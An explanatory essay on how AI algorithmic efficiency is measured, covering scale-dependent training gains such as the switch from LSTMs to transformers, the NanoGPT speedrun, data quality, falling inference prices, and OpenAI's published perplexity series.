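If training became 10 times more efficient each year, it would be a million times more efficient after six years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and in Epoch AI's February essay, Ho finds a gain that large hard to believe because the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Release dates and benchmark scores can't settle the matter because they don't show which changes made the later models better, but experiments can help. In an ablation experiment, researchers take a modern model, swap one component for its older equivalent, train both versions and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. This gives the compute-equivalent gain from that one change. If they repeat the experiment at several model sizes, they can plot loss against compute for each version and see whether the gain stays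 the same as models grow.

### Two curves with different slopes

Suppose an old method and a new one have the same irreducible loss, and their losses above that floor are

$$\text{old: } 3\left(\frac{C}{10^{16}}\right)^{-0.06} \qquad\qquad \text{new: } 3\left(\frac{C}{10^{16}}\right)^{-0.08}$$

With 10¹⁶ FLOP the two methods do equally well. With more compute, the new method's loss falls faster. Setting the two expressions equal gives the compute at which the new method matches the old one:

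$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{10^{16}} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{10^{16}}\right)^{0.75}$$

| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100 |

Each of the three gains is correct at its own scale, so no single number describes how much more efficient the new method is. Below 10¹⁶ FLOP the new method is worse, and a researcher who could only do very small runs would reject it. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same in every row, and the change would be scale-independent. A change whose gain varies with compute, as it does here, is scale-dependent.

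### Retraining the methods of 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho's team estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. They began with a small model of 3.6 million parameters that used the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They changed one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and measured the compute needed for a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached.

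| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal before each layer | Rescaling it after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
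| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

No single change doubled efficiency, and the gains overlap. The team built a "retro" transformer by undoing improvements to the activation function, the rescaling, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule all at once. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it measured only 1.33 times as efficient. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines had improved.

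They also trained an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, whereas a transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, again far less than the 21.7 that multiplication predicts. For changes that are hard to test in such small models, the team used published estimates of the gains: about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total is only about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

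The scaling experiments supply most of the missing factor. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted these curves:

$$\text{transformer: } L = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad\qquad \text{LSTM: } L = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The transformer's curve is steeper than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, and changing the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) also made little difference to the slope. Over the range of these experiments, the later refinements helped about equally at every model size, while the switch from LSTMs to transformers helped larger models more.

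The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan and colleagues, recommended in 2020 that most of any extra compute go into more parameters. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach's team calculated, rather than measured by experiment, how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule, assuming the Chinchilla scaling law is correct. Their formula gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

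Finally, they extended all the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain | In doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (still using Kaplan's rule) | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share is measured in doublings. Two changes account for 88% of the doublings. The reconstructed total is equivalent to a gain of 2.1 times a year over the eleven years, and is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5.

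### When a rising trend contains no new ideas

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a world in which everyone switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, the usual method would record a tenfold algorithmic gain over those years, even though nobody had improved an algorithm during that time.

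For the invented curves above, the gain is $(C_{\text{new}}/10^{16})^{1/3}$, where $C_{\text{new}}$ is the new method's compute. If a developer adopts the new method once and then quadruples its compute every year, the measured gain grows by a factor of $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6, each year. Gundlach and colleagues get nearly the same figure from their fitted curves. The compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers growing at that pace, the gain over an LSTM rises 63% a year. The same series' gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of 2.

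The 63% is a real saving only when compared with training a giant LSTM, which nobody would do. A yearly rate of progress therefore means little without the older method it is measured against, and a fast rate relative to a 2012 method doesn't imply that developers are still improving the methods they use now.

It also means the gains went mostly to developers with large budgets. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach's team estimates a total gain of perhaps 20-fold from 2012 to 2023, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's Law over ten years.

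Forecasters who extend past efficiency trends usually assume the trends will continue whatever happens to compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) forecasts that growth in training compute will slow by around 2029, as investment or chip-making capacity runs short, and that AI progress will slow perhaps two or three years later. If much of the efficiency trend comes from growing scale, both sources of growth in effective compute, training compute and efficiency, would weaken at the same time.

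Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tries to estimate how much more slowly efficiency improves when models don't grow. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach's results, in which efficiency doubled about every 7 months for models that grew with the industry's budgets. For models held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose 155-fold, which Forethought converts to a doubling about every 13 months. Gundlach spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023, which gives a doubling every 18 months. Both rates are too optimistic as forecasts because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

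Progress at constant compute could still be fast. Someone could find a method with a much steeper curve, or a large number of scale-independent improvements. Forethought points out that if each level of compute brings different methods within reach, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at today's level. But finding scale-dependent methods takes large experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as observing that many techniques look good in small runs and disappoint in large ones. A method that looks poor in small runs but works well in large ones would be easy to miss.

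Forethought concludes that a government cap on the size of training runs would hold for longer than a threefold annual decline in required compute suggests. Trying to suppress new algorithms while compute keeps growing would work less well than expected, because scale makes the good ones obvious. For example, in 2026 even a badly built transformer would outperform an LSTM by enough for somebody to notice.

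### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and about 40 training tokens per parameter, so training it took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The headline figures apply to training runs with about 65,000 times more compute. Ho calls this kind of extrapolation heroic, and notes that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

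Over such a wide range of compute, small errors in the slopes greatly change the estimated total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Their estimate for the same period also changed between versions of the paper, from 6,930 in an earlier version to about half that in the current one. The statistical error of the fits is tiny by comparison. The greater risk is that the LSTMs were not trained with the best settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well but published very little about scaling LSTMs. The team accepts that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope.

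The share of gains attributed to Chinchilla depends on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. For many models, only the developer knows which rule it followed.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the role of scale. The team counts mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute.

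The two big changes contribute most of the gains in all of the team's sensitivity tests, but the 88% is a share only of the gains the team could account for. If the missing factor of 6.5 came entirely from scale-independent changes, the share would be 72%. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with compute seems well supported, at least at small scale, but the exact percentages deserve much less weight. Ho also observes that models improved a good deal in the year before his essay although training compute grew little, which scale can't explain.

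### A weaker test of the same idea

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large models, and compute-independent ones, which help at every size. It first estimated gains from published results. The original transformer, for example, matched or beat the best earlier translation systems with a small fraction of their compute, for an estimated gain of 20 to 50 times. The estimate for mixture-of-experts designs is 7 to 11 times. The upper figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which also differ in many other ways, including the chips used. Among the compute-independent techniques, rotary encoding and layer normalization each had an estimated gain of about 1.7 times. FlashAttention, which reorganizes how a chip moves data during training,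 had a factor of 1, meaning no gain, because it saves time rather than FLOP.

They then trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each.

| Technique | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
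| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

(In these runs, FlashAttention on its own barely changed the number of FLOP needed but cut training time by a fifth to a third.)

Sanderson and colleagues read the table as support for their classification, because the compute-dependent techniques hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one. But the larger model is only twice the size, which is a very short range for inferring a trend, and the compute-dependent techniques didn't help at either size. The supposedly compute-independent gains weren't constant either, since the combined gain fell by almost half. Two figures also look wrong. Both forms of attention reached a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should give a gain of at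 least 1.

A critic replying to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the team's summary of the work for Epoch AI, objected that the experiments don't show whether gains depend on compute. The critic also disputed the claim that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop, since the three biggest on the list all began in tiny models. Both objections seem right, but neither conflicts with Gundlach's result, because a method invented in a small model can still produce much larger gains in a large one.

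### The NanoGPT speedrun

An open contest documents improvements in much more detail, though all at one small scale. Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the least time. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and every record comes with its code. Thirty-six people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

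METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, used an AI coding assistant to help it go through all 77 records and classify where each idea came from. Ideas that contributors took directly from a paper or a software library multiplied the speed by 6.7. Ideas they adapted with significant changes contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas that originated in the contest contributed 1.6, only about a seventh of the progress in logarithmic terms. METR also judged how deep each idea was, and found that shallow and moderate changes accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. One record, a 30% speed-up, came largely from switching to a newly released library for attention, the step in which tokens draw on information from one another.

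Contributors to the first 20 records mostly applied what other researchers had already published. Only one of those records came from an invention, the Muon optimizer, which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. After the first 20, a third of the records came from inventions.

This affects how to turn the speed-up into a yearly rate. If the 31-fold gain counts as progress made during the 22 months of the contest, the rate is 6.5 times a year. If most of the gain came from catching up with improvements the field had made since GPT-2 in 2019, it should be spread over seven years. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads it this way and gets about 1.6 times a year. METR notes that a separate analysis by Whitfill gives a similar rate. Since most of the gain came from imported or adapted ideas, the slower figure is the better estimate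 of how fast methods for small models have been improving. It also fits the retraining experiments, which imply 1.58 times a year for models of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, although the two figures cover different periods and the close match is partly luck.

The speedrun measures minutes instead of FLOP, but this makes little difference. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each record and found that improvements other than FLOP savings cut the time only about 1.1-fold, perhaps because the starting code was already well optimized for the chips.

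The contest provides less evidence about large models. Gains on a second track, with models of about 350 million parameters, were similar but slightly smaller, and the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. The record also omits failed attempts. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR later estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

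### Better data

In the retraining experiments and the speedrun, every model learns from the same text or draws on the same collection of text, so these tests can't detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that such gains make up most of what people attribute to algorithms. He compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions written by other models. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure old forum posts, but no benchmark tests that knowledge. Millidge also points to the money that developers pay data suppliers. Epoch AI finds the case plausible and notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. This spending is good evidence that developers value data, but it doesn't show how much compute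 the data saves.

The most direct test is Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, made up of web pages selected by a program trained to predict which ones improve a model. Loss on any one collection would favor models trained on similar text, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

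These two factors also overlap. Their product would be 44, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But that result applies to scores at one level of compute and doesn't imply that the compute savings multiply.

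Patel and Han caution against extending the result too far. Careful filtering helps small models more than large ones because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text. A developer that filters heavily may also run out of text and have to repeat it. Forethought cites a study that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. Small runs can also lead people to underrate better recipes, since many of these exist to keep very large runs from failing. The experiment did not cover synthetic data, expert-written text or post-training, where the leading developers now do much of their data work.

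*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives another reason for caution. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, with fewer than 30 billion training tokens, compared with his estimate of 100 billion for the original. But OpenAI had probably trained on the same text many times, and some of the saving came from using fresh text. Gundlach guesses that improving the text without adding more of it was worth a factor of 2 to 4 over the period. He is more willing to credit data for progress on specialized tests, such as the advanced mathematics problems of FrontierMath.

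Byrnes breaks down a larger gap, between GPT-2 and Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. He suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the machine and 8 from better data. He did not measure these factors but chose them to show that his account can add up. Data has the largest share, as it does in Patel and Han's numbers.

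Distillation is less likely to explain most of the recent progress, because the 6-fold yearly fall that Ho's team found on the capability index already excludes distilled models. Ho says that some studies also tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data and still found very fast rates, so he doubts that data can explain everything.

Better data is probably the largest source of pretraining gains in small models on the benchmarks that most recent estimates use. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on large models. The finding about data is compatible with Gundlach's finding that gains come mainly from the transformer, because his team measured loss on ordinary web text. A developer that buys thousands of expert-written mathematics problems can raise its benchmark scores considerably while barely changing that loss, so analysts who track loss and analysts who track benchmarks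 can disagree about where the same model's improvement came from.

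## How are efficiency gains in running models measured?

Measuring inference efficiency directly requires knowing how many FLOP a model uses to complete a task. Developers of closed models don't publish that figure, or the parameter counts that would let others calculate it. They do publish prices, so most estimates start from what customers pay and try to remove the effects of everything except software.

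### What goes into the price of a task

The price of a completed task is roughly a product of five terms:

$$\text{price per task} = T \times F \times \frac{h}{u} \times m$$

$T$ is the number of tokens the model processes and $F$ is the FLOP per token. $h$ is the hardware cost per FLOP if the chips always run at peak speed, and dividing $h$ by the utilisation $u$ accounts for the time they spend waiting. The seller's margin, $m$, is the ratio of price to cost.

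In a hypothetical example, a model with 50 billion parameters needs about 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a task of 10,000 tokens takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s rents for $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second. The task costs a tenth of a cent at full utilisation and half a cent at 20% utilisation. If the seller charges twice the half-cent cost, the customer pays one cent, or $1 per million tokens.

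If the price then falls by half, any of the five terms could be responsible. Software can change $T$, $F$ and $u$. The price of hardware depends mainly on chip makers and cloud companies, and the margin on competition. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze token prices within six weeks. A price cut on an existing model may therefore save no computation.

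The formula also treats all tokens alike, although sellers charge different prices for different types. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. At low reasoning effort, about 90% of the tokens were cached input, which is text that the model had already processed and whose intermediate results the provider had kept. These tokens made up only 27% of the bill. Output tokens made up 54% of the bill despite being under 4% of the total, because each cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. An average price per token is therefore a poor guide to the cost of such a task unless it is weighted by the task's mix of token types.

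### How software reduces the cost

The simplest way to save is to use a smaller model, which developers can make perform well by training it on more or better text, or by distillation. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in late 2021. By September 2024, a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and cost $0.08 per million tokens, a 750-fold drop in price. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the FLOP per token fell nearly 60-fold. The remaining factor of about 13 covers hardware, utilisation and margins together.

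Sparse models, mainly mixture-of-experts designs, also need fewer FLOP per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs roughly a tenth of the FLOP of a dense model of the same size. The provider still has to keep all 30 billion in memory and route tokens among the experts. These overheads probably explain why *The Price of Progress* found that dense models were the best value at the lowest levels of accuracy, while sparse models were better value at higher levels. The sparse models were often newer as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

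Lowering numerical precision, which means using fewer bits for each number (8 instead of 16, for example), lets a chip do more operations per second and reduces the data it has to move. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that lower-precision formats raised the computation available per dollar by up to 10 times. This gain comes partly from hardware and partly from software, because the chip must support the format and the model must still work well with less precise numbers.

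Batching raises utilisation. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must read the parameters from memory. Suppose the 50-billion-parameter model above stores each parameter in one byte, and the chip reads 5 trillion bytes a second. Reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.1 milliseconds, so a chip that serves a single user is idle 99% of the time. If it serves 50 users together, it produces 50 tokens each time it reads the parameters, and utilisation rises to 50%. The memory each conversation needs and the time users are willing to wait limit the size of the batch.

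Better training can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which retells an Epoch AI analysis, compares two OpenAI models on the same set of mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score about 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 matched that score at low effort with 5 million. Outsiders don't know how many FLOP either model uses per token, so the computation may have fallen by a larger or smaller factor than the token count.

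### Removing hardware and margins from the price

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, is the most careful published attempt to estimate software gains from prices. The team collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. They multiplied the lowest price for each model by the number of tokens it used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. This gives the cost of running the whole benchmark, which accounts for models that have a low price per token but use many tokens.

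They did this for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each benchmark, they fitted

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}) + \beta_2 t$$

where the logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and $t$ is time in years. The price of a fixed score then falls by a factor of $e^{-\beta_2}$ a year. The main fits leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, because a customer who cares only about those two things would not choose it.

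| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, after removing hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | too few models | too few models |

The figures are yearly falls in price, with 90% intervals. The team summarizes the first column as a fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The software data are too limited to rule out zero fall.

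The team used the second column to remove profit margins. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. To remove hardware gains, they used an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. Multiplying 4.6 by 0.7 gives 3.2, and the mathematics result is almost the same, so they put the software gain at about 3 times a year.

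The same arithmetic works on any price fall. Suppose the price of a task falls 8-fold in a year. Hardware has become 1.3 times cheaper, and the seller, which used to charge four times its cost, now charges twice its cost. The software gain is

$$\frac{8}{1.3 \times 2} \approx 3.1$$

The software gain would be 5.1 if the margin had fallen by a factor of 1.2, and 1.5 if it had fallen by a factor of 4. Outsiders rarely know the margin, and an error in their guess causes a proportional error in the estimated gain.

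Using open models is a reasonable but imperfect way around this problem. If the gap between the first two columns measured only changes in margins, margins would have shrunk 2.5-fold a year on mathematics but only 1.15-fold on science, even though sellers charge the same price per token for both subjects. Differences between the models in the two samples may explain some of this, but it seems more likely that closed models improved faster at mathematics for technical reasons. The method would wrongly count that improvement as a change in margins and remove it.

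The estimate of 3 times a year also depends on the choice of models. With all open models included, the price of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone would explain. For mathematics, the software gain drops to 1.9 times a year. The team attributes this to many developers aiming for other things, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't test. That is plausible, but it means that the estimate of 3 describes the best-value open models, not a typical one. The estimate also combines savings from fewer tokens, fewer FLOP per token and better utilisation, so it is broader than a fall in the number of operations.

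### Why other price trends look so different

Epoch AI had earlier found much faster falls in the price per token. Using data up to early 2025, it tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach each of several scores on six benchmarks. These prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. For prices from January 2024 onwards alone, the median was 200.

The extreme rates come from very few models. The 900-fold rate is the trend in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four models released over seven months, with prices falling from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI left out reasoning models because their long answers make a price per token misleading. It checked some of its trends against the full cost of running a benchmark and found similar falls, though in one case the rate was 200-fold instead of 400-fold.

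*The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026), by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, counts the tokens used as well as their price. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. The cost falls by 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new and by 32% two years later. Over a full year, those rates would mean a 75-fold fall and a less than 5-fold fall, so measured progress will be much faster in studies that track recent achievements than in studies that track old ones. This may be partly because the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until others catch up, though Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* says the report does not test this explanation. If it is right, the fastest falls partly reflect shrinking profit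 margins rather than better software.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices by looking at the whole market instead of the cheapest models. Zhu estimated each model's capability from many benchmarks, then used a regression to estimate how the list price per token changed at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The list prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and half of the decline occurred in two months of 2025.

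| Source | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score, without reasoning models | to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| *The Plunging Price of Thought* | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | since 2023 | 13-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a benchmark with best-value models | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
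| Zhu | Tokens at constant capability, all listed models | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell from the data whether it had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. In the November revision, Zhu withdrew the per-task result of the August version. The inconclusive result doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate, because Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study.

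A customer who always switched to the cheapest adequate model could have cut costs 5- to 13-fold a year. Most customers don't switch that often, and much of the saving comes from hardware and competition. The best available estimate of the saving from software alone is about 3-fold a year, but it is based on a few dozen prices of open models.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

Spending per task can rise while token prices fall. Suppose last year's best model answered a hard question with 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, for one cent. This year's best model costs $1 per million tokens but uses 50,000 tokens to reason, so an answer costs five cents. The best available answer then costs five times as much, even though the price per token has fallen 10-fold. An answer of last year's quality may now cost a tenth of a cent, if some model priced at $1 per million can still produce it with 1,000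 tokens.

*The Price of Progress* finds this pattern in real prices. The cost of running the top-scoring model at the time on its three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. Among the best-value models, about half of the improvement on GPQA Diamond went along with higher spending. (For the seven models that set records, holding cost fixed made no difference, though this is a very small sample.) Higher spending explained much less of the improvement on mathematics and software.

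### Trading training compute for inference compute

The cost of inference can fall because developers use more compute in training. For example, they may train a small model on more text than would minimize the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

For example, suppose both exponents in the scaling law from the first section are 1/3 (an invented value). Loss is then lowest for a given amount of training compute when the penalty for too few parameters equals the penalty for too little data. Assume Chinchilla, in the first row of the table below, is at that point. Halving the parameters multiplies the parameter penalty by $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. To keep the loss the same, the data penalty must shrink to 0.74 of its old value, which takes $0.74^{-3} \approx 2.5$ times as much text.

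| Parameters | Training tokens for the same loss | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| 35 billion | 3.5 trillion | 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| 17.5 billion | 20 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| 8.75 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

The 35-billion-parameter model takes 23% more compute to train than the original and half as much to run, so it saves compute overall once it has processed about 2 trillion tokens for users. Halving the number of parameters again takes much more training compute, and a third halving is impossible because the penalty for too few parameters would alone use up the whole allowance. All three feasible models use the same algorithm, but an analyst comparing the largest with the smallest would record a 4-fold efficiency gain by looking only at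 inference, or a 3.6-fold efficiency loss by looking only at training.

Developers can also make the opposite trade by having a model reason step by step, which uses more compute per answer instead of more training compute. This suits someone with a few hard questions, but training a better model may be cheaper for a service with millions of users.

It is therefore safest to check the compute used for both training and running a model before accepting a claimed gain. In Scher's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one needed less training compute but wrote about seven times as many tokens. Each of those tokens took about 24 times fewer FLOP, because the newer model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, while the older one uses all 72 billion. The computation per test therefore also fell, by a factor of about 3.4. This estimate ignores the extra arithmetic that long texts require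 and any compute spent on teacher models.

During reinforcement learning, a model has to generate huge numbers of attempts at tasks. Each attempt requires running the model, so more efficient inference also makes this part of training more efficient.

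## What does OpenAI's published perplexity series show about its efficiency?

Outsiders have made most of the estimates so far, using public benchmarks, prices and small experiments. Developers have better data, because they know how much compute each of their models took and how well it predicts text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published part of this data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The post gives a series of loss figures for OpenAI's base models (models that have finished pretraining but not post-training), starting with GPT-3.5. The series covers only the models' performance, but measuring an efficiency gain also requires the compute used to reach the same performance.

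### What the figures measure

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To test it on text it has not seen, the developer looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of the perplexity. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, so the third token contributes most of the loss. The loss is their average, 1.03, and the perplexity is 2.8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

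The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on these numbers to judge its pretraining. He concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. This choice also means the figures can't be compared with losses on ordinary text, such as the NanoGPT speedrun's target of 3.28.

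### A flat stretch, then a steep fall

The table lists the values given in the text of the post and the perplexities calculated from them, on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
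| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to long-standing questions |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

A model with loss $L$ gives the correct next token a typical probability (the geometric mean) of $e^{-L}$. This was 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4, and it is 47% at a loss of 0.76. It would reach about 50% in the range that Pachocki expects next.

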